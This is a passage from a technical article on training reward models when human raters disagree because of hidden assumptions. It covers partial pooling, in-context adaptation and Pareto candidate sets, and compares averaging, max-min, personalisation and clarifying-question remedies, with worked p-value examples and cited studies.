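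The slope α_j and the offset β_j both come from few ratings, so Raj pulls each estimate towards the average for all raters, a method called partial pooling. The rater's own estimate gets the weight

ω_j = τ² / (τ² + V_j)

where τ² is the variance of the true values across raters and V_j is the uncertainty of this rater's estimate. Suppose offsets vary between raters with a standard deviation of 10 points, and single ratings vary by 20. With four ratings, V_j is 20²/4 = 100 and ω_j is 0.5, so a rater who averages 12 points above the pooled prediction gets an offset of 6. With 36 ratings, the offset would be 10.8.

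Raj tested this on 1,394 real PRISM participants. The typical error in predicting a rating fell from 25.5 points with one line for everyone to 23.3 with partial pooling, a reduction of 8.6%. Fitting each rater a separate line without pooling gave 23.7. Most of the gain came from the offsets, which helped even after Raj shuffled the reward model's scores. Partial pooling beat the common line once a rater had given five ratings, but did worse with around three. Separate lines needed about 20 ratings per rater to beat it. Even with all the data, predictions got worse for 28% of participants. Raj recommends checking minority raters separately, because the method pulls people with few ratings most strongly towards the average.

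The share of pairs ranked correctly was 68.3% with and without the correction, because a line with a positive slope never changes which response scores higher. Like the reliability β in the refined Bradley–Terry formula, a slope can't reverse the p-value pair for group 2 without reversing every other pair too. Partial pooling of this kind is useful for predicting ratings, but it doesn't address hidden priors.

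### Adapting from examples in the input

Instead of fitting anything for a new rater, a developer can put the rater's past choices into the model's input. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, analyse a simple version:

P(rater chooses A over B) = σ(m · Uφ)

Here φ is the difference between the two responses' features, and U is a matrix learned in training. The vector m is the average of the feature differences in the rater's examples, each multiplied by +1 or −1 depending on which response the rater chose.

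Sun and colleagues prove that this model can make wrong predictions for some raters however many examples it gets, because the average choice levels off as preferences get stronger. On a pair with a preference gap of 1, choices coded +1 and −1 average 0.46, and with a gap of 4 they average 0.96. A fixed multiplier that turns 0.46 back into 1 turns 0.96 into about 2.1 instead of 4.

The researchers conclude that two-way choices are fundamentally insufficient for adapting to unseen raters, but their proof covers just a single simplified layer that can only apply a fixed multiplier. An ordinary logistic regression on the same features would undo the levelling-off and recover the rater's weights, given enough varied choices.

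Their remedy is to record how long each choice takes, since people tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. In a standard model of decision times,

gap = ½ × (average coded choice) / (average response time)

In simulations with GPT-2, giving the model response times as well raised accuracy from 69% to 88% on raters unlike those in training, but lowered it slightly, from 93% to 91%, on raters like those in training. In real data from 42 people choosing between gambles on snacks, accuracy with 16 examples rose from 63% to 71% for people held out as a new group.

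Response times would be harder to use for AI responses. By this formula, group 1 raters would decide on the p-value pair only about 10% faster than people with no preference, and differences in reading speed could easily hide that. The method also averages times over several raters of the same type, which requires knowing the types first. A fast choice indicates a strong preference but doesn't show whether a belief or a value produced it.

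### Sets of candidate rewards

Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, learn a whole set of reward functions, or of trained policies, without rater identifiers or a known number of groups. Each preference label is a test that a candidate passes if it ranks the pair as the label does. A candidate is Pareto-optimal if no other candidate passes all the same tests and at least one more. The search works as follows:

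1. Start with random candidates and put the labels in random order.
2. Keep only the candidates that pass the first label, then the second, and so on. If none of those left pass a label, skip it.
3. When one candidate remains or the labels run out, copy a survivor into the next generation.
4. Repeat with new random orders until the generation is full, change the candidates slightly at random, and start again.

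If two labels conflict, the earlier one takes precedence, so different orders preserve different sides of the disagreement. For a new rater, the developer picks the candidate that best fits a few of that person's labels. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues prove that the best policy for each group is Pareto-optimal if the labels contain no noise.

The converse doesn't hold. Suppose ten unrelated pairs each have labels in both directions. A candidate can rank each pair either way, which gives 1,024 combinations, all Pareto-optimal. If there are two real groups, at most two of these combinations describe them. With noisy labels, a labeling error early in the order can also determine which candidate survives. Each candidate is consistent across items, but as with pairwise calibrated rewards, it may not match any rater's views.

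| Design | Data for training | What a new rater supplies | What it assumes about priors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group reward models | Several labels per identified rater | A few labels, to estimate the group | Everyone holds one of a few priors |
| Prompt-weighted mixture | Pooled labels, some with stated context | Nothing, or a stated context | None; components may be criteria |
| Rater vector | Several labels per identified rater | A few labels for the encoder | Priors and values share one vector |
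| Shared dimensions | Labels from many identified raters | Enough labels to fit the weights | The same weights apply to every prompt |
| Partial pooling of scale | Numerical ratings from identified raters | About five ratings | None; only scoring habits differ |
| Examples in the input | Several labels per identified rater or type | Past choices, perhaps with response times | Past choices reveal whatever matters |
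| Set of candidates | Pooled labels | Enough labels to pick a candidate | Each prior yields one consistent ranking |

### Tests on real raters

The most direct comparison on real people favours the pooled model. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, built a benchmark from PRISM and Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare anonymous models. They kept only people with at least five comparisons, prompts that seemed open to personal taste, and pairs of responses on which AI judges disagreed. They put half the people in the test set. Besides VPL, they tested PAL, which places each rater among a few prototypes, and GPO, which predicts preferences from a handful of examples. The table shows accuracy with two sizes of Llama model.

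| Reward model | Arena, 3B | Arena, 8B | PRISM, 3B | PRISM, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled Bradley–Terry | 69% | 68% | 62% | 64% |
| VPL | 57% | 55% | 58% | 58% |
| PAL | 61% | 57% | 57% | 54% |
| GPO | 54% | 57% | 55% | 56% |

The comparison isn't equal, because the pooled model also learned from the unfiltered data, which contained about 23,000 training comparisons from Arena and 44,000 from PRISM. The benchmark's training set had only 23 Arena users and 280 PRISM users. But developers face the same choice, since filtering for people with enough labels discards most of the data.

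Ryan and colleagues ran a fairer test by adding personal information to the pooled model. They had a language model guess why a person had made their past choices, keep the guesses that helped predict other choices, and write a short description of the person. Adding these descriptions, with or without examples of past choices, slightly improved the pooled model in three of six settings, but each improvement was within the margin of error. The descriptions helped more when a language model acted as judge without further training. Its accuracy on Arena rose by about 0.8 points for each additional past comparison, up to the 15 they tested.

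Training a separate model for each person can also make results worse. *Test-Time Personalization* (2026) used reward models to select among candidate texts, and on product reviews the individually trained models did worse than the pooled one. On another task, however, the pooled model did no better than random selection. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) found that general reward models also had much room for improvement, and that larger models did not always do better. A 7-billion-parameter model scored between 66% and 75% across three topic areas, while a 20-billion-parameter model from the same family scored between 63% and 67%.

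These results are consistent with the small extra gain from personal labels in PRISM-X. They don't rule out useful groups, because the typical Arena user in the benchmark had only seven comparisons, and the typical PRISM user 22, on topics they had chosen themselves. A few labels are usually enough to place a rater in a known p-value group, but only if the labels all concern similar pairs.

### Separating beliefs from values

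A reward model designed for hidden priors would keep beliefs about the situation apart from judgements of what is good in it. One way to do this is to combine a value function u, shared by everyone, with a belief p_g for each group:

r_g(x, y) = Σ_z p_g(z | x) × u(x, y, z)

Here z is the situation, such as a beginner or a student asking. The formula resembles the one for shared dimensions, but here the dimensions have fixed meanings and the weights can change with the prompt. If the prompt contains a clue c, Bayes' rule updates the belief:

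p_g(z | x, c) ∝ p_g(z | x) × P(c | z)

A clear statement that a beginner is asking overrides the prior by putting all the probability on beginners, so group 2's predicted chance of choosing the plain response would match group 1's. A remark five times as likely to come from a student would lower group 2's predicted chance from 31% to 16%.

The developer would first fit u on prompts that state who is asking, using labels from all groups, and then hold u fixed while fitting each group's belief on bare prompts. Fitting u first is necessary because bare prompts alone can't separate u from the groups' beliefs. If groups still disagree when the prompt states who is asking, the model also needs a value term for each group, v_g(x, y, z), added to u. A penalty on v_g would keep it near zero unless a larger value is needed to fit the labels from prompts with stated context.

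This design is a proposal that the studies above don't test, though some of its parts exist separately. Lang and colleagues modelled an evaluator's beliefs, but only for one simulated evaluator. Pitis and colleagues trained reward models that take context into account, and MiCRo changes its weights when a prompt states what the user wants. A flexible rater-vector model might also learn to ignore a rater's prior when the context makes the situation clear, if its training data contained enough such prompts. Building that rule into the model should reduce the number of prompts needed, but it requires listing the possible situations in advance. If the list omits the situation that divides raters, the resulting error will go into the estimates of their beliefs and make those estimates meaningless.

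### Checks before use

A developer should first repeat the held-out-rater test from the latent-class models, giving the model zero, one, three, five and then ten labels from each new rater. The baseline should be a pooled model trained on all the available labels, including those from people with too few for personalisation. The developer should also report how many raters the personal model predicts less accurately than the pooled model does. If accuracy stays the same when someone else's past labels replace the rater's own, the gain didn't come from information specific to that rater. The test set also has to be large enough to detect a gain of one or two points. Ryan and colleagues' test, with 89 Arena users, had a margin of error of about 5 points.

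The next check tests the personal model on topics held out of training. If the model learns raters' groups from statistics prompts, and medical prompts divide raters just as strongly but into unrelated groups, it would predict 50% of the medical choices correctly. A pooled model that always predicted the more popular response would get 54%. The pooled model is the better choice for topics where the personal model is less accurate.

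The last check compares the model's predictions with new labels from the added-context test. If group 2 switches to the plain response when the prompt mentions a beginner, but the model predicts no change, the model has treated a belief as a value. If the model predicts a switch that doesn't happen, it has made the opposite mistake.

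## Deciding what to train for when groups still disagree

A developer who knows the groups and the assumption that divides them still has to choose a response to train for. They can measure the fact in dispute, write an assumption into the raters' instructions, average the groups' preferences, protect the group that would do worst, personalise responses, or train the assistant to ask the user a clarifying question.

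A third response to "What is a p-value?" helps to compare these options. Response C either asks who the answer is for or answers briefly at both levels. Suppose it is worth 1.5 points to every reader. That is less than the 2 points for a response at the right level, because the reader has to reply or read more, but much more than the 0 points for one at the wrong level.

| | A (plain) | B (technical) | C (asks or covers both) |
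|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1's estimate (80% beginners) | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| Group 2's estimate (30% beginners) | 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Average of the two groups | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Lower of the two estimates | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| True value if 60% of askers are beginners | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| True value if 80% of askers are beginners | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 |

C has the highest average and the best worst case. It would also win a vote, because two equal groups would choose it over A 59% of the time and over B 64%. But if 80% of the people who send the prompt are beginners, A is worth more. The raters' labels depend on who they imagine is asking, so the labels would be the same whatever the true share of beginners. This part of the disagreement has to be settled with data on who sends the prompt, because no way of counting votes can reveal that share.

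### Measuring the disputed fact

If a share p of askers are beginners, A is worth 2p on average and B is worth 2(1 − p). A is therefore the best of the three responses when p is above 75%, B when it is below 25%, and C in between.

The developer doesn't need a very precise estimate of the share of beginners. If 80% of a random sample of 250 askers were beginners, the estimate would be about two standard errors above the 75% boundary. Mistakes near the boundary also do little harm. If the true share were 70%, training for A would lose only 0.1 points per asker compared with C.

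It is harder to find out who is asking. Usage records rarely show how much someone knows, although follow-up messages may reveal it. The developer could survey some users or have the assistant spend a few weeks asking users how much they know, but people who reply may differ from people who leave. The share of each group also varies between products, such as a homework app and a statistics package, so each product needs its own estimate.

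Even with perfect measurements, the choice of what to train for depends on values. If 80% of askers are beginners and the rest are students, choosing A over C raises each beginner's score by 0.5 points and lowers each student's by 1.5. A's average score is 0.1 points higher, but a developer who wants to protect the worst-off asker would still choose C.

### Writing the assumption into the instructions

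*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways of collecting labels. Descriptive annotation encourages raters to apply their own views, so the labels record the range of views among them. Prescriptive annotation tells raters to apply one view, set out in the guidelines. The researchers argue that developers should deliberately choose one approach, because otherwise the labels neither capture a range of views nor reflect a single view consistently. OpenAI told the InstructGPT contractors to infer the writer's intent as best they could, which arguably commits to neither approach.

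In an experiment, three groups of 20 people labelled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. People in the group that gave their personal view agreed with one another 73.9% of the time on average, compared with 93.7% in the group that followed detailed guidelines. The third group saw only a short definition of hate speech and agreed 72.5% of the time, so the definition alone did not visibly increase agreement.

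For the p-value prompt, a developer could tell raters, "Assume that the asker is a beginner unless the prompt suggests otherwise." If raters followed this, both groups would choose A over B 88% of the time. They would do so even if the product were for professional statisticians, so high agreement doesn't show that the assumption is true. It makes sense to first measure what share of askers are beginners. If it were 60%, the developer could tell raters that the asker is a beginner on 60% of copies of the prompt and a student on the rest. About 58% of labels would then favour A over B in both groups.

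Anyone can read the assumption in a prescriptive guideline and object to it. But guidelines never cover every case, even when they run to 300 pages, as Röttger and colleagues say Facebook's moderator guidelines do, and their writers may overlook minority views. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that raters usually don't record which guideline they relied on for each label, and proposes that they should. A developer who stored the assumption about who was asking with each label could reuse the labels when the product's audience changed.

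### Averaging the groups

If the developer can't measure the fact or the groups differ in values, the developer may want the response with the highest average value across groups. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* proves that anonymous labels don't generally reveal which response that is.

If the developer knows which labels came from the same person, even if only two labels can be linked at a time, they can estimate how much preferences vary and partly correct for it. The paper also gives an exact method for training an assistant directly on labels, without a reward model. This method needs a label from every group on every pair, and uses only the pairs on which all the groups agree.

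The p-value example shows why this works. If one rater from each group compared A and B, both would choose A 23.8% of the time and both would choose B 16.0% of the time. The log odds of A when they agree are therefore 0.4. Dividing by the number of groups gives 0.2, exactly the average of the groups' gaps of 1.2 and −0.8, whereas pooled labels give 0.16. However, the method wastes the 60% of comparisons on which the two raters would disagree. The paper proves that with more than three groups, no exact method of this type can use disagreements. Fitting a reward model for each group and averaging the scores would use all the labels, but the developer would have to train and store several models.

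In a test with three simulated groups that preferred long, short and medium-length text, reward models trained on unanimous labels matched the true average ranking in 93.9% of cases, compared with 89.6% for pooled labels. But when the groups differ in their priors, even the exact average can mislead. If one group puts the chance of a beginner at 80% and another puts it at 30%, their average gap of 0.2 is the same as that of a single rater who puts it at 55%, so training on that gap means acting on the raters' average guess.

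Halpern and colleagues describe a rule called the maximal lottery, which gives each response a probability rather than a score. It sets the probabilities so that no other mixture of responses would win more than half of its comparisons against this one. If one response beats every other, as C does here, the assistant always gives that response. If three responses beat one another in a cycle by equal margins, it gives each a third of the time. For raters who follow the Bradley–Terry model and rarely change their answer to the same comparison, this rule has close to the best worst-case guarantee on average value that anonymous labels allow, though it still depends entirely on the raters' votes.

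### Protecting the worst-off group

A high average can hide a bad result for a minority. If more than 90% of raters came from group 1, the average of the raters' estimates would favour A over C, although group 2 thinks A is worth only 0.6. Max-min training instead looks for the assistant π that maximises the lowest group score:

max over π of [min over groups g of (average of r_g over π's responses)]

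In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) sort raters into groups and fit a reward model for each group. They then find the group whose reward model gives the assistant's current responses the lowest average score, update the assistant to raise that score, and repeat. Like ordinary RLHF, the method penalises large changes to the assistant.

They tested this on groups of users that GPT-4 simulated. With ten majority users for every minority user, a single reward model predicted 72% of the majority's choices but only 42% of the minority's. In three experiments, assistants trained on such imbalanced data beat the starting model in 45–46% of comparisons by the minority's standards. Max-min assistants did so in 56–60%, without doing worse by the majority's standards. But ordinary training on equal numbers from both groups achieved 52–54% by the same minority standards. With only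 50 test prompts, max-min training's remaining advantage could be due to chance.

According to *MPO* (2025), max-min training is also unstable because its objectives compete, and it requires several reward models and compute-intensive reinforcement-learning updates.

A deeper problem is that preference labels don't fix the zero point of a group's scores. Between A and B, max-min favours A, whose lower score is 0.6 against 0.4 for B. Adding 1 to all of group 1's scores would change none of its predicted choices. But B's lower score would rise to 1.4 while A's stayed at 0.6, so B would win. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* proves more generally that if a rule combines only the groups' scores for a response, it must be a weighted average to give the same ranking for every set of scores that fits the labels. This excludes max-min and Nash welfare, which multiplies the groups'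 scores. A developer who wants either rule needs extra information about absolute value, such as whether raters find each response acceptable.

Regret avoids the zero-point problem because it compares each response with the group's own favourite. For group 2, whose favourite is C, the regret of A is 1.5 − 0.6 = 0.9. The largest regret across the two groups is 0.9 for A, 1.2 for B and 0.1 for C. Min-max-regret training minimises this largest regret. *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Subgroups* (2024) develops the approach for machine learning in general.

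Max-min and min-max regret can favour different responses. Suppose everyone knows that the asker is a beginner. Most raters value A at 2 and C at 1.5, while a few harsh raters value A at 0.5 and C at 0.6. Max-min favours C because its lowest score is 0.6, compared with 0.5 for A. Min-max regret favours A because the harsh raters score it only 0.1 below C, while the other raters score C 0.5 below A. However, to use min-max regret, the developer has to know the best response for every group, which is hardest to estimate for small groups. The groups' scores also have to be in comparable units, because a group that answers more consistently will appear to have larger gaps between its scores, and so larger regrets.

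A small group may also be noise, such as raters who answer at random. Their scores would be almost the same for every response. If those scores were the lowest of any group's, max-min training would keep optimizing for them, and small errors in their scores would determine the result. Under min-max regret they would have little influence, because no response would score much worse for them than any other. With either rule, a developer should protect only groups that reappear in new data and whose members answer repeated questions consistently.

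### Personalising

When users differ in values, a developer can give each user what suits them instead of choosing one set of values for everyone. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* makes an exception for cases where a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual preference.

Personalisation is a poor fit for a rater's prior about who is asking, because that prior concerns other people. For example, a statistics student who works as a rater may belong to group 1. If that student asks the assistant what a p-value is, a model fitted to their ratings would favour the plain response, which is worth 0 to them. The assistant needs information about the user's own situation.

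Personalisation may also entrench a false belief. If records showed that 80% of askers were beginners, a model personalised to group 2 would still score responses as if only 30% were. The harm would be greater if, for example, the assistant favoured answers that assumed a false belief about medicine. Halpern and colleagues warn that personalising can reinforce people's existing views, and cite calls to limit it. One safeguard would be to personalise only the part of a preference that remains after people learn the relevant facts.

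In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, An and Du (2026) describe protecting minority values without unstable over-personalisation as an open problem. They also worry that someone could manipulate the model serving a particular subgroup.

Inferring raters' assumptions also raises privacy concerns. A rater who assumes that a question about self-harm comes from someone at risk may be drawing on experience they never chose to disclose. In their Malaysian study, Chua and colleagues told participants how they would use the responses, allowed them to withdraw, and kept identifying details separate from the judgements. A developer could also delete each rater's group membership after estimating the groups' preferences, since training a single assistant doesn't require it. Personalising, however, requires a profile of each user, which is a reason to prefer asking.

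### Asking, or answering both ways

Asking the user is worthwhile if the extra turn is less of a burden than the risk of a wrong guess. Suppose asking leads to a response worth 2, minus a penalty c for the extra turn. If most users are beginners, and p is their proportion, asking is better than giving the plain response whenever c is below 2(1 − p). The limit is 0.8 with 60% beginners, 0.4 with 80% and 0.1 with 95%. An assistant that asked every time would therefore annoy people on prompts where one kind of user is much more common.

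Asking also helps only if people answer honestly. A beginner has no reason to pretend to be a statistics student, but someone who wants to break into a computer system has good reason to claim to be a security researcher. Asking is therefore less useful when raters disagree about safety.

AI judges may discourage clarifying questions even where they would help. On underspecified prompts in *Diverging Preferences*, an AI judge gave an average of 8.48 out of 10 to responses that covered several interpretations and 6.94 to responses that asked for clarification. This fits the WildBench cases in which responses that asked for clarification lost five times out of six. Other differences between the responses may explain part of the gap. The experiments also date from 2024, so newer judges may behave differently.

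Part of the problem is that a judge who sees only a clarifying question can't see the better answer that would follow, and human raters who compare single replies have the same difficulty. Training on these judgements could teach the assistant to guess instead of asking. A developer could instead show judges the whole exchange, including the user's answer and the assistant's next response.

Covering both cases takes no extra turn, but developers may miss suitable responses if they record only one winner per prompt. In Chua and colleagues' study, the first of the three responses won on 57 of the 107 prompts, the second on 36 and the third on 14. Yet most participants found the first acceptable on 79 prompts, the second on 80 and the third on 73. Ties exaggerate the contrast, because 44 prompts had no single winner and the researchers broke those ties arbitrarily.

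Still, asking raters which responses are acceptable gives a developer information that asking for a single winner doesn't. If raters accepted any response worth at least 1 by their own estimate, group 1 would accept A and C, and group 2 would accept B and C. The developer could then favour C because both groups accept it. Similarly, people who would choose different dates for Malaysia's independence might all accept a response that explained both 1957 and 1963.

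### A threshold rule

Saravanan and colleagues propose a simple rule for choosing between remedies, based on the two quantities that repeat labels and a tie button reveal:

1. If the non-binary share, α, is above a threshold, query, meaning ask for more information or abstain.
2. If α is below its threshold but persistent disagreement, τ, is above its own, personalise.
3. If both are below their thresholds, denoise, meaning treat the disagreement as noise and average it out.

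In their simulation, both thresholds were 0.15. The p-value pair has a τ of 0.21 and an α of 0 if no rater would use a tie button. The rule would therefore recommend personalising, although measuring who asks or having the assistant ask would be better. If more than 15% of raters pressed a button marked "depends on who is asking", the rule would recommend querying instead.

A developer can improve the rule by running the added-context test before personalising. If stating who is asking removes the disagreement, they should measure that fact or have the assistant ask about it. If a more precise instruction removes it, they should rewrite the instruction. Personalising, averaging and protecting the worst-off group are then options for whatever disagreement remains. An and Du note that it is unresolved who should choose the weights in such rules, and how others could challenge the choice. It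 is also unresolved who should choose the thresholds, and how others could challenge them.

The rule needs many labels when a pair is close to a threshold. For the p-value pair, the paper's worst-case bounds require more than 40,000 pairs of repeat labels and about 170,000 single labels to guarantee the right recommendation with 95% confidence, although about 1,000 of each would usually be enough. A developer would therefore have to apply the rule to collections of similar prompts, such as all short questions about statistics.
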